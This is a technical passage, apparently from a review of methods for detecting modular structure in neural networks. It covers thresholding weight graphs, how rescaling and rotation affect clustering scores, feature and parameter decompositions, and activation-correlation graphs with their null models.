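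Anyone thresholding a neural network also has to decide whether to keep the top 10 per cent of weights in the whole network or in each layer. Ranking all the weights together amounts to setting one absolute threshold for that network, and can leave some layers with no connections. Ranking each layer separately avoids this, but hides any real differences in how many strong connections the layers have. *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters* (2022), a study of electrical recordings from the scalp, found that proportional thresholds substantially distorted the structure of the graph, and that a difference between groups could appear or disappear depending on the threshold.

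Backbone filters judge each edge against the other edges of the same node. M. Ángeles Serrano and colleagues published a well-known one, the disparity filter, in 2009. For a node with $k$ edges, it takes the share $s$ of the node's total weight that an edge carries, and keeps the edge if

$$(1 - s)^{k-1} < \alpha.$$

The left side is the probability that an edge would have at least this share if the node's weight were divided among its edges at random. If a node has 256 edges and $\alpha = 0.05$, an edge must carry about 1.2 per cent of the node's weight to be kept, which is three times the average. The filter keeps structure among weakly connected nodes that a single cut-off would delete. But in a neural network it can also keep the largest connection of a neuron that has almost no influence on the output, and it can delete all the connections of a neuron whose weights are large but equal.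 The EEG study found that data-driven filters can give significantly different results from an ordinary threshold with the same density.

The remaining option is to keep every edge with its weight. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off and loses no information, but the scores of dense graphs stay close to chance and are hard to interpret on their own. Networks also remain hard to compare. Van Wijk and colleagues note that two weighted networks can differ in their total weight and in how it is distributed, and that these differences affect the measures much as density does in a thresholded graph.

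### When real groups can't be found

A network can have real groups that are too faint for any algorithm to find. Researchers study this with graphs in which they plant the groups themselves. If there are two equal groups, and a node has on average $k_{\text{in}}$ edges to its own group and $k_{\text{out}}$ to the other, any difference between the two numbers might seem enough to reveal the groups. In fact, an algorithm can do better than guessing only if

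$$k_{\text{in}} - k_{\text{out}} > \sqrt{k_{\text{in}} + k_{\text{out}}}.$$

An algorithm can recover groups only if the difference between a node's average number of edges inside its group and outside it exceeds the detectability limit. With 16 edges per node, the difference must be more than four, for example 11 edges inside and five outside. With 100 edges per node, it must be more than ten, so a split of 56 to 44 is enough. Below the limit, random variation in the edges hides the groups, and by a result from information theory, no algorithm can recover them.

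In *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025) extended the limit to graphs with edge weights. They first considered groups that affect which edges exist but not their weights. Variation in the weights is then noise. If the weights follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the required difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times greater than with equal weights, so it is better to ignore the weights. They also considered the opposite case, in which edges are equally common everywhere and only their weights depend on the groups. An unpruned neural network is like this, since every allowed edge exists and only the weights provide evidence of groups.

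Watanabe and colleagues set every edge above the threshold to 1, which discards part of that evidence. For example, a layer might have 256 neurons on each side and weights drawn from normal distributions centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.1 within the two groups and 0.9 between them. Connections within a group are then typically 22 per cent stronger than those between groups.

| Edges kept | Q of the two groups | Best Q in a shuffled layer (approximate) |
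|---|---|---|
| All, with their absolute weights | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Strongest half, set to 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Strongest 10 per cent, set to 1 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Strongest 1 per cent, set to 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The groups have their highest Q at the strictest threshold, but there they score lower than an accidental split of a shuffled layer. They stand out most from the shuffled layer when we keep all the weights, even though their Q is then only 0.05. This result depends on the example, in which both the moderate and the large weights follow the groups. If only the largest weights followed the groups and the rest were noise, a threshold would help.

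A network can also have detectable groups when its Q is no higher than a random graph's. With 16 edges per node, two planted groups at the detectability limit have a Q of 0.125, while the values in Reichardt and Bornholdt's paper imply that the best accidental split of a random graph into two has a Q of about 0.19. McDiarmid and Skerman note that the highest Q reliably distinguishes graphs with planted groups from random graphs only when the groups are stronger than the limit by some constant factor.

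Reichardt and Bornholdt estimated how strong the structure must be for four planted groups to score higher than accidental ones. At least 8 of a node's 16 edges must stay within its group, but 35 of 100 are enough in a denser graph. A denser graph can therefore reveal weaker structure if its extra edges carry some information. Thresholding removes edges, so it helps only if those edges were mostly noise.

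### A threshold that changes the conclusion

In the 300-run experiment of Watanabe and colleagues, the threshold decided whether modularity appeared to be related to performance at all. For the three-part task, they correlated Q with the error on new data at three thresholds and three strengths of L1 regularisation. At the strongest regularisation, the correlations were:

| Threshold | Correlation between Q and error |
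|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.24 |
| 0.3 | −0.43 |
| 0.6 | +0.04 |

With 300 runs, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.06, so these differences are too large to be sampling noise. A researcher would conclude that modular networks perform better if they used only the threshold of 0.3, but would find no relation if they used only 0.6.

The likely explanation is that 0.1 was too low and 0.6 too high. Q was lower overall at low thresholds, which Watanabe and colleagues take as a sign that more connections between the unrelated parts had survived. A threshold of 0.6 probably deleted connections that the networks needed, especially since strong regularisation makes all weights smaller. With weaker regularisation, the correlations at 0.6 were −0.44 and −0.55, which is consistent with this explanation. A threshold that is reasonable for one network can therefore remove connections that another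 needs, even if the two differ only in a training setting.

The near-zero correlation on the Japanese municipal data is therefore hard to interpret. Modularity may have no bearing on performance there, or the threshold may have been wrong for those networks. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the analysis on the real data at several thresholds. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their clusters are robust and others sensitive, and say that researchers need a way to tell which are which.

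### Networks that are sparse from training

Applying a threshold after training gives the graph of a different network from the one that was trained. The trained network used its weak connections, and thousands of them together can have a large effect. One way to avoid this problem is to make the network sparse during training, so that it learns to work without the missing connections.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They then looked for the smallest set of units that could still do a simple task when all other units were held at their average activation. One such task was closing a Python string with the right kind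 of quotation mark. The circuits they found were roughly 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In such a network, a missing edge means there is no connection, so nobody has to decide after training which weights are small enough to ignore. The graph includes every weight through which one unit can directly affect another. Researchers still have to choose the density before training, and a sparser model of the same size predicts text less well. The findings may also not apply to ordinary models, which can spread a computation over many small weights.

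Sparsity from training doesn't make a high Q more meaningful either. A random graph with only two connections per unit would score about 0.7. Gao and colleagues judged their models by the size of the circuits for specific tasks, which is more direct evidence of separable parts than a clustering score. Anyone who computed Q or n-cut for these models would still have to compare the scores with those of shuffled copies, as with pruned networks.

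### Choosing a threshold in practice

If a network isn't already sparse, researchers should first check whether it still works without the deleted edges, by setting those weights to zero and measuring the network's accuracy or loss. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 98 to 60 per cent at some threshold, the clusters found at that threshold describe a network that no longer does the task well. If researchers retrain it to recover the accuracy, they should cluster the retrained weights. Brain researchers can't run this test, because deleting an edge from their graph doesn't change the brain. In a neural network the test takes little compute, and it sets an upper limit on the threshold that doesn't depend on the clustering score.

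It is better to compute the score at many thresholds within the range where the network still works, including no threshold, and to report the whole curve. Each point needs its own baseline from shuffled copies with the same density in every layer. For absolute and proportional thresholds, shuffling a weight matrix before or after deleting the weak edges makes no difference, because these rules depend only on the values of the weights. A backbone filter also depends on which weights share a neuron. With this filter, one should shuffle first and then filter the copies, so that the baseline includes any structure the filter creates.

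If researchers then pick the threshold where the network stands out most, they have to do the same for each shuffled copy. Suppose they try 50 thresholds and report the largest gap between the network and its copies, in standard deviations. Even a network without structure will look more modular at some thresholds than at others by chance. To correct for this, they can find each copy's largest gap over the same 50 thresholds and compare the network's largest gap with those.

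The clusters can change sharply between thresholds even when Q changes smoothly. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that changing a few edges changes the highest Q only slightly but can change the best partition completely. For example, when the resolution limit causes the best partition to merge two cliques joined by a single edge, deleting that edge splits them. Researchers who want to know which neurons belong together should therefore compare the partitions from one threshold to the next, for instance by counting the pairs of neurons that stay in the same cluster.

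The scores of different networks remain difficult to compare even with matched baselines. Van Wijk and colleagues found that dividing a measure by its value in random networks can make it depend on density even if the original measure didn't. They studied path length and how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, but the same happens with Q. A graph of 1,000 nodes that consists of two equal, disconnected groups has a Q of 0.5 for that split at any density. Dividing this by the random values from the formula gives 5.4 at density 0.1 and 1.6 at density 0.01, although the two graphs are equally well separated.

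## Rescaled weights, ignored biases and the choice of units

Baselines and thresholds both take the weights of a trained network as given. In a ReLU network, however, the size of a single weight is partly arbitrary. Someone can change many of the weights, and with them the score, without changing what the network does. This is a more basic objection to weight graphs than density or depth, and it has four premises:

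1. The score depends only on the graph, and the graph depends only on the absolute values of the weights.
2. Many settings of the weights and biases give exactly the same output for every input.
3. Some of these settings have very different scores.
4. Some of the settings with different scores also carry out the same computation, step by step.

The first premise is true by construction. The fourth matters because modularity concerns how a network reaches its outputs. Two programs can print identical results even if one is divided into separate functions and the other is tangled, and a good measure should score them differently. If two networks produce the same outputs, a difference in their scores is a fault in the measure only if they also work the same way internally.

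### Rescaling a neuron

Rescaling meets the other three premises. For any positive number $c$,

$$\max(0,\; cz) = c\,\max(0,\; z),$$

so multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ also multiplies its activation by $c$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change, and every neuron in the next layer receives the same input as before. The only difference is the unit of the activation, as if it were a length in centimetres instead of metres.

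In this example, a network has two modules, each with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. In each module, one hidden neuron is pure, with a weight of 2 from the module's input and a weight of 2 to the module's output. The other is mixed, with weights of size 1 from both inputs and to both outputs. All biases are zero. The total edge weight is 16, of which 12 lies inside the modules.

| Version of the same function | $f$ | Q | n-cut |
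|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pure neurons scaled by 10 | 0.917 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| Mixed neurons scaled by 10 | 0.583 | 0.083 | 0.835 |

In the second row, each pure neuron has an incoming weight of 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.2, so its edges, which all lie inside a module, add up to 20.2 instead of 4. Since $c$ can be any positive number, the inside share can take any value between 0.5 and 1 without changing the function.

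Scaling a whole layer strengthens the depth effect. A uniform network with five weight matrices of equal total weight has an n-cut of 0.4 when we cut at mid-depth. If we scale every neuron in the third hidden layer by 10, the third matrix becomes ten times heavier and the fourth ten times lighter, and cutting the fourth gives an n-cut of 0.05.

Comparing the network with shuffled copies doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling only reorders the rescaled weights within each matrix. In the example, half the positions in each matrix lie inside a module, so shuffled copies scored on the same two groups have an average inside share of 0.5 in every version. Scaling the pure neurons therefore increases the gap between the network's inside share and that average from 0.25 to 0.417.

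In practice, researchers cluster each copy afresh, which makes the effect of scaling harder to predict. Scaling the pure neurons leaves two weights of 20 that dominate the first matrix. In 12 of the 28 ways to place them, these weights join different inputs to different hidden neurons. Each can then form the core of a separate cluster, so these copies may be easy to divide too, and scaling can raise or lower relative clusterability.

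### Normalising the weights

Filan and colleagues dealt with this problem in one set of experiments, where they trained networks with a penalty for being hard to cluster. Training could have reduced the penalty by rescaling neurons, without making the networks more modular. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had an L2 norm of $\sqrt{2}$, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. They chose $\sqrt{2}$ to match a common way of initialising ReLU networks. With this rescaling, all three versions in the table have the same inside share, 0.757.

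They describe this step only for those experiments, and the graphs behind their other MLP results use the trained weights unchanged. For convolutional networks they correct for batch normalisation, as Hod and colleagues do, which removes one arbitrary scale but leaves another. One can still multiply the learned factor $\gamma$ and its offset by $c$ and divide the next layer's weights from that channel by $c$.

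It isn't clear how much this affects their results, because training doesn't choose the scales freely. Suppose a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have norms $a$ and $b$. With L2 regularisation, its share of the penalty after rescaling is proportional to

$$c^2a^2 + \frac{b^2}{c^2},$$

which is lowest when the two norms are equal. The penalty thus pulls each neuron towards one particular scale, and L1 regularisation has a similar effect. Without either, the scale depends on the initial weights and the course of training. Normalising the trained MLPs and their shuffled copies and scoring them again would show how much the scale matters.

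The norm chosen for normalisation is also arbitrary. If we set the incoming norms in the example to 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, the inside share is 0.770. More seriously, normalisation exaggerates the importance of neurons that hardly matter. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both have a norm of 0.01, it has almost no influence, but after normalisation its incoming edges are as strong as those of any other neuron. Wang's coupling coefficient for transformers similarly divides by the size of both components, so rescaling doesn't affect it, but a weak component counts as much as a strong one.

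### Weights that do nothing

Ignoring biases creates a different problem. A neuron with inputs between 0 and 1, incoming weights of 3 and 4, and a bias of −8 never activates, because the sum is at most −1. The graph still includes all its edges, and since its activation is always zero, its outgoing weights can have any values without affecting the network's output.

Suppose each module in the example gains a silent neuron with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 10. These neurons don't change any output, but they raise the inside share from 0.75 to 0.929 if their edges stay inside the module, and lower it to 0.214 if their edges all cross to the other module.

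The normalisation above can make this worse. With the bias included, the neuron with weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 9.4, so the rescaling shrinks its incoming weights to 0.45 and 0.60 but makes its outgoing weights 6.7 times larger. It would be better to run the network on the data and delete the neurons that are never active before clustering, but the analysis would then no longer use the weights alone.

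A weight can also be irrelevant because its input never varies. Some pixels near the edges of MNIST images are black in every training image, and so always have value zero. In the MLPs of Filan and colleagues, each such pixel has 256 weights that have no effect. Without regularisation, these weights keep their random initial values throughout training and add noise to the graph. If an input is always 1, its weight acts as a bias. If that weight is 5, setting it to 0 and adding 5 to the bias removes an edge from the graph without changing the computation.

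Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) treat the general case in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the activations of a layer satisfy a fixed linear relation on all the data, each neuron in the next layer has one free weight. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, a neuron that receives weights of 1 and 1 from them would behave the same with weights of 5 and −3, but the total absolute edge weight would be four times as large. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight penalties push training away from such needlessly large weights.

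They also describe a way to change the weights around a pair of neurons without changing the network's outputs. Two ReLU neurons are "synchronised" if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Suppose two chains run side by side, each with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and all weights equal to 1. If the inputs are always positive, both hidden neurons are always active, so they are synchronised. We can make the second hidden neuron compute the sum of both inputs, then subtract the first hidden neuron's activation at the second output. The outputs stay the same, but the inside share falls from 1 to 0.667.

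This example is a weaker objection than rescaling, because premise 4 is doubtful. The altered network adds two numbers and later undoes the addition, so someone could reasonably call it less modular. Bushnaq and colleagues also don't expect exact synchronisation to be common in real networks.

### Features spread over neurons

Even with the right edges, neurons may be the wrong nodes, because a network may spread each feature over many neurons. It can also represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at once, which is called superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a toy network that represents five features in a two-dimensional layer. A graph with two nodes for that layer can't put the five features into separate clusters, however independent they are.

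In a transformer, the coordinates of the residual stream are not just shared between features but arbitrary. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out why. Let $x$ be the vector in the stream, $W_{\text{in}}$ the matrix through which an MLP layer takes its input, and $W_{\text{out}}$ the matrix through which it adds its output. Now rotate the stream with an orthogonal matrix $R$, for which $R^TR$ is the identity, and replace the two matrices by $W_{\text{in}}R^T$ and $RW_{\text{out}}$. The input to the layer's neurons is then

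$$(W_{\text{in}}R^T)(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

exactly as before, and the output has the right rotation to add to the stream.

The rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, as *ARO* (2026) explains. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically that the function then stays the same, to about $10^{-14}$, and finds that rotating the stream without adjusting the matrices changes it. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to run language models with 4-bit numbers. The normalisation step between layers can restrict which rotations work. RMSNorm divides the vector by its size, so it allows any rotation. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the rotation must leave one direction in place, but infinitely many rotations still qualify.

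A rotation can make perfect modules disappear from the graph. Suppose the stream has two coordinates. Neuron A adds to the first coordinate and neuron B takes its input from it. Neurons C and D do the same with the second coordinate. All weights are 1. With neurons and coordinates as nodes, the graph has two disconnected parts and a Q of 0.5. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each neuron has edges of weight 0.71 to both coordinates, and Q for the same groups is 0. A still has no effect on D, because its contributions through the two coordinates cancel, but the graph uses only the absolute values of the weights. Wang's coefficient avoids this problem by comparing components directly, since rotation doesn't change the angles between their directions.

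### The case for neurons

The hidden neurons of an MLP layer can't be freely rotated in this way, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. For example, rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), while applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71). ReLU neurons can be reordered and rescaled without changing the network's function, but mixing them usually changes it. Neurons are therefore a less arbitrary choice of node than residual stream coordinates.

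There is also some evidence that neurons are useful units. The main alternative is to use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, with each direction meant to be one feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with these features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a question required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

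This supports using neurons as nodes when tracing a particular task, but it doesn't show that clustering the whole network would find the same groups. In the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, zeroing groups of neurons failed to separate two unrelated tasks, even though tanh also acts on each neuron separately. One possible reason is that tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so a network can mix neurons in that range with little effect on its output.

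### A basis built from interactions

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find better nodes in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions but that the features needn't line up with neurons. Their method replaces the neurons of each layer with new directions:

1. Find the directions along which the layer's activations vary most (its principal components), drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
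2. Compute how the next layer's features respond to small changes in each direction, over the whole dataset.
3. Rotate to directions that separate these responses as far as possible, drop those with no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The method works backwards from the last layer and removes several of the faults above. Rescaling a neuron no longer matters because step 1 fixes the scale, and the method drops directions that never vary or have no effect. An edge is the typical influence of one feature on another over the data, measured with integrated gradients, which add up a feature's effect as it goes from zero to its actual value.

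They then clustered the graph with Leiden, weighting each edge by the logarithm of its size relative to the smallest edge that matters for accuracy. The logarithm comes from the theory in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which each separate link between two modules limits how freely the modules' weights can vary independently. If links below 0.01 are negligible, a link of 0.1 is ten times the threshold and a link of 1 is a hundred times, so on a log scale two links of 0.1 count as much as one link of 1. An ordinary weight graph would count the two links as 0.2. The derivation assumes that these limits are independent, which the paper calls a rough approximation.

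The first test was a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Such networks solve the task with waves of a few different frequencies, so each frequency should form a module. The clusters mostly matched the frequencies in one of five trained networks, but Bushnaq and colleagues selected that network because it was the simplest, and they halved the resolution factor in Q to get this result. The clusters in the other four networks were less clear, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is unreliable. This is discouraging because researchers rarely know as well as they do here which modules to expect.

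The new directions did better on MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, although these networks classified fewer than half the images correctly. With only 25 edges between each pair of layers, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Each layer had a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the direction separates the two categories. Principal components spread the same distinction over several directions.

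The method failed on GPT-2 small. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most others were no easier to interpret than principal components. Deleting 80 to 95 per cent of the edges in a layer caused a fairly large loss of accuracy, and the researchers found no evidence of modularity in the graph. They suspect that the model has more features than dimensions. In that case no rotation could separate the features, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks modules.

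### Graphs of learned features

Sparse autoencoders allow more features than dimensions. These features can be the nodes of a graph, but researchers have defined the edges in different ways. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) links features that tend to be active in the same block of 256 tokens, though features can be active together without one affecting the other.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links features in different layers by several measures of similarity and clusters the graph with Louvain and Leiden. Many clusters have a clear meaning. In one, an early feature responds to the word "special" in several contexts, and a later feature responds only to "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. But the simpler clusters are often long chains with one feature per layer, all active on similar tokens.

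Such a chain is probably a single variable that the residual stream carries forward, rather than a group of parts that work together. A graph of 1,000 separate chains of equal weight would have a Q of 0.999, an almost perfect score, even if the model had no modules larger than one feature. This resembles the depth artefact in MLPs.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead starts from circuits, sets of features that together produce a certain behaviour. It merges similar features within each circuit and then clusters features by how often they are merged. For circuits that continue a sequence of numbers, one cluster helps recognise an opening bracket, and another contains features that detect repeated context. These clusters group features by similar roles rather than strong links, so they can't show whether one group of features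 works independently of another.

Learned features are also flawed as nodes because their number depends on the researcher's choices. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, which changes the graph. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports this kind of splitting in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. It also argues that such tools approximate a network with functions of a different form, so their features are hard to trace back to the weights that perform the computation.

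### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and later versions made it more practical. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_i u_i v_i^T,$$

where each piece takes its input from one direction, $v_i$, and sends its output along another, $u_i$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training looks for pieces of which only a few are necessary for any given input. The others should be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

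This test depends on what the weights do, not on their size. Rescaling a neuron or rotating the residual stream doesn't affect which pieces are necessary, and the weights of a silent neuron are never necessary. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the known parts almost exactly on the toy network with five features in two dimensions and on another with 40 features in ten dimensions. The first method had found parts about 10 per cent too small.

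*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. To test the pieces on more than random removals, the decomposition's training also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. The decomposition had 9,972 pieces in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text.

The pieces don't match the original model perfectly. The original had a prediction loss of 2.71, and the full set of pieces 2.72. With only the pieces marked as necessary for each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. When a 20-step search looked for the worst combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove, removing the worst it could find changed the outputs moderately, but a 160-step search made the results about 30 times worse. The researchers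 don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but the longer search's result leaves some doubt about which pieces each input needs.

Using 2 per cent of the pieces for each token also doesn't show that a network has modules, because each token could use a different mixture, with no stable groups among the pieces. The paper includes a method for clustering pieces into larger components, but the researchers rarely used it because most pieces were interpretable on their own.

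## Clustering neurons by their activations

Graphs of activations avoid two problems with weight graphs, which depend on arbitrary scales and include connections that do nothing. To build one, researchers run the network on a dataset, record every neuron's activation on every input, and use the correlation between each pair of neurons as the edge weight. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 doesn't change its correlations, and a neuron that is always silent isn't correlated with anything, so it drops out of the graph. But the score now depends on the dataset as well as the network, and two neurons can have a strong edge even if no signal passes between them.

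### Measures of correlation

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. If $a_{ik}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $k$ and $\bar{a}_i$ its average over all inputs, then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (a_{ik} - \bar{a}_i)(a_{jk} - \bar{a}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_{ik} - \bar{a}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (a_{jk} - \bar{a}_j)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relation between two neurons' activations is to a straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so a neuron's lowest activation counts as 1, the next as 2, and so on. It measures how consistently one activation rises or falls as the other rises, whatever the shape of the curve. The table compares the two correlations on five pairs of neurons. Apart from the relation described for each pair, the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

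| Relation between the two neurons | Pearson | Spearman | Squared Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, but both reach 50 on the same one of 1,000 inputs | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated, but both rise by 10 on the same 1 per cent of inputs | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One is the exponential of the other | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| One is the exact opposite of the other | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| One is the square of the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

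Rank correlation protects against a single outlier, but it can also hide a rare feature that both neurons detect, because most of the ranking reflects small differences among inputs where the feature is absent. Squaring the correlation discards its sign, so two exactly opposite neurons get the strongest possible edge, even though after a ReLU they would never be active on the same input. That may be reasonable if one responds to brightness and the other to darkness. None of the measures detects the last relation, although one activation completely determines the other.

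Hod and colleagues use the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons' activations. They chose a rank correlation because networks are non-linear, so there is no reason to expect the relation to be linear. They take activations from before the ReLU because a very negative value may carry information about whether a feature is present. For a convolutional channel, they first sum the absolute values over the whole map. If these values also come from before the ReLU, a channel that is strongly negative everywhere gets a high total, even though the ReLU sets its output to zero.

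Keeping the sign of the correlations would separate negatively correlated neurons, but Q and n-cut assume non-negative edge weights. For example, n-cut divides by sums of neurons' degrees, which can be zero or negative if some edges have negative weights. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes a version of Q for signed graphs and another defined directly for correlation matrices.

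### Sampling noise fills the graph

In an activation graph, nearly every pair of neurons has an edge, including pairs in the same layer or in distant layers. For the main MLPs of Filan and colleagues, an activation graph can have 1.65 million edges, about four times as many as the weight graph. Most of these edges may be noise, because even unrelated neurons almost never have a correlation of exactly zero over a finite sample. Over $n$ independent inputs, their squared correlation averages about $1/n$.

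Each of these edges is weak, but there are very many of them. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons in 20 groups of 50, with a squared correlation of 0.1 between neurons in the same group and no true correlation between groups. There are 24,500 pairs inside groups and 475,000 between them. With 100 inputs, the pairs inside groups have a total edge weight of about 2,450, and noise gives the other pairs a total of 475,000 × 0.01 = 4,750. The inside share is therefore 2,450/7,200, or 0.34. (This ignores noise inside the groups, which changes the result only slightly.)

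| Inputs | $f$, squared correlation | Q, squared correlation | $f$, absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The network is the same in every row, but a researcher who used 100 inputs could judge it far less modular than a researcher who used 10,000 would. Squaring the correlations helps because it shrinks small ones more than large ones. With absolute values, a third of the edge weight still lies between the groups at 10,000 inputs.

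Larger networks need more data. A network of 10,000 neurons in groups of 50 needs 10,000 inputs to reach the inside share of 0.84 that the smaller network reached with 1,000. The inputs also have to be independent. Ten thousand tokens from 100 documents contain much less information than the same number of tokens, each from a different document, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style.

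### Null models for correlations

MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, show that the usual null model of Q doesn't suit correlations. In a graph, the expected edge weight between two nodes is $d_i d_j/2m$. If the edge weights are correlations, with each neuron's correlation of 1 with itself included, a neuron's degree works out as its covariance with $S$, the sum of all the neurons' standardised activations. The total $2m$ is the variance of $S$. The expected weight is therefore

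$$\frac{d_i d_j}{2m} = \mathrm{corr}(a_i, S) \times \mathrm{corr}(a_j, S).$$

A pair of neurons counts towards a cluster only if its correlation exceeds this product. But the expected correlation between unrelated neurons is zero.

The error does little harm when all groups are the same size, because every pair then has the same expected value, but it matters when the sizes differ. MacMahon and Garlaschelli give an example with 1,000 signals in eight groups, where signals are perfectly correlated within a group and uncorrelated between groups. With 125 signals in each group, the expected correlation is 0.125 for every pair. With groups that range from 4 to 502 signals, it is 0.75 inside the largest group and nearly zero inside the smallest. The largest group is then the hardest to detect, because its correlations exceed their expected value by only 0.25. A graph of squared correlations has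 the same bias in this example, since squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

The null model also allows correlation matrices that no data could produce. If neurons A and C each have a correlation of 0.9 with neuron B, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. Randomly rewiring a graph or shuffling the entries of a correlation matrix does not enforce such constraints.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli replace the null model with one from random matrix theory, which describes the correlation matrices of pure noise. For $N$ unrelated neurons recorded on $n$ inputs, with both numbers large, nearly all the eigenvalues of the matrix lie between

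$$\left(1 - \sqrt{N/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1 + \sqrt{N/n}\right)^2.$$

For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, this range is 0.47 to 1.73. An eigenvalue above 1.73 indicates that some neurons vary together more than noise alone would produce. If the correlations inside the 20 groups above are all positive, each group produces an eigenvalue of about 16.5.

They define three null models for different situations. The first has no correlation between different signals and suits unlimited data. The second contains the noise part of the matrix, which they rebuild from the eigenvalues up to the noise limit. The third adds the largest eigenvalue, which represents a "global mode" that moves all the signals together. In their data on 445 stocks over 2,500 days, the noise limit was about 2, but the largest eigenvalue was about 175 because most stocks rise and fall with the market. An image's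 brightness might similarly affect most neurons in a vision network.

These corrections need signed correlations and more inputs than neurons. As *Introduction to correlation networks* notes, the first null model keeps every term of the sum if all the correlations are positive, so the best partition puts everything in one cluster. Squared correlations always have this problem because they are never negative. The corrected scores also tend to be much lower than ordinary Q, and MacMahon and Garlaschelli warn against reading them on an absolute scale. They also acknowledge that the largest eigenvalue doesn't always represent a global mode.

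The choice of null model can determine whether clusters are significant. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested several null models on five datasets and compared the highest score with scores from randomised matrices. With the null model that removes noise and the global mode, none of the datasets had significant clusters. Two other null models proved unsuitable, one of which led to significant clusters even in a matrix from a random model.

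A simpler baseline is to shuffle each neuron's activations across the inputs, independently of the other neurons, then recompute the correlations. This keeps every neuron's range of activations and always produces a valid correlation matrix. But neurons in the same network all respond to the same inputs, so almost any network will score higher than its shuffled version, even before training. An untrained network run on the same data is a stricter comparison.

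### When the inputs are correlated

Neurons' activations can also be correlated because features of the dataset are correlated. Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in photographs, using one set of neurons for each count, with no connections between the sets. Ducks cast shadows, so photographs with many ducks tend to have many shadows, and the two sets of neurons have correlated activations.

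Suppose each set has 50 neurons, with a squared correlation of 0.8 between neurons in the same set. If ducks account for half the variation in the number of shadows, the squared correlation between a duck neuron and a shadow neuron is 0.4. The inside share is then 0.66 and Q is 0.16. In a dataset where ducks and shadows vary independently, the same network would have an inside share of 1 and a Q of 0.5. Collecting more photographs like those in the first dataset wouldn't raise the scores, because ducks and shadows really are correlated in them.

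The opposite error, separating neurons that work together, is also possible. A network that adds two numbers may have one neuron for each number. If the numbers vary independently in the dataset, the two neurons are uncorrelated, even though the sum depends on both.

One partial check is to compute the graph on several datasets with different correlations between features. Clusters that appear on all of them are less likely to come from correlations in the data. But the check requires knowing which features to separate, and it doesn't show that neurons in the same cluster work together.

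### Similar responses and similar effects

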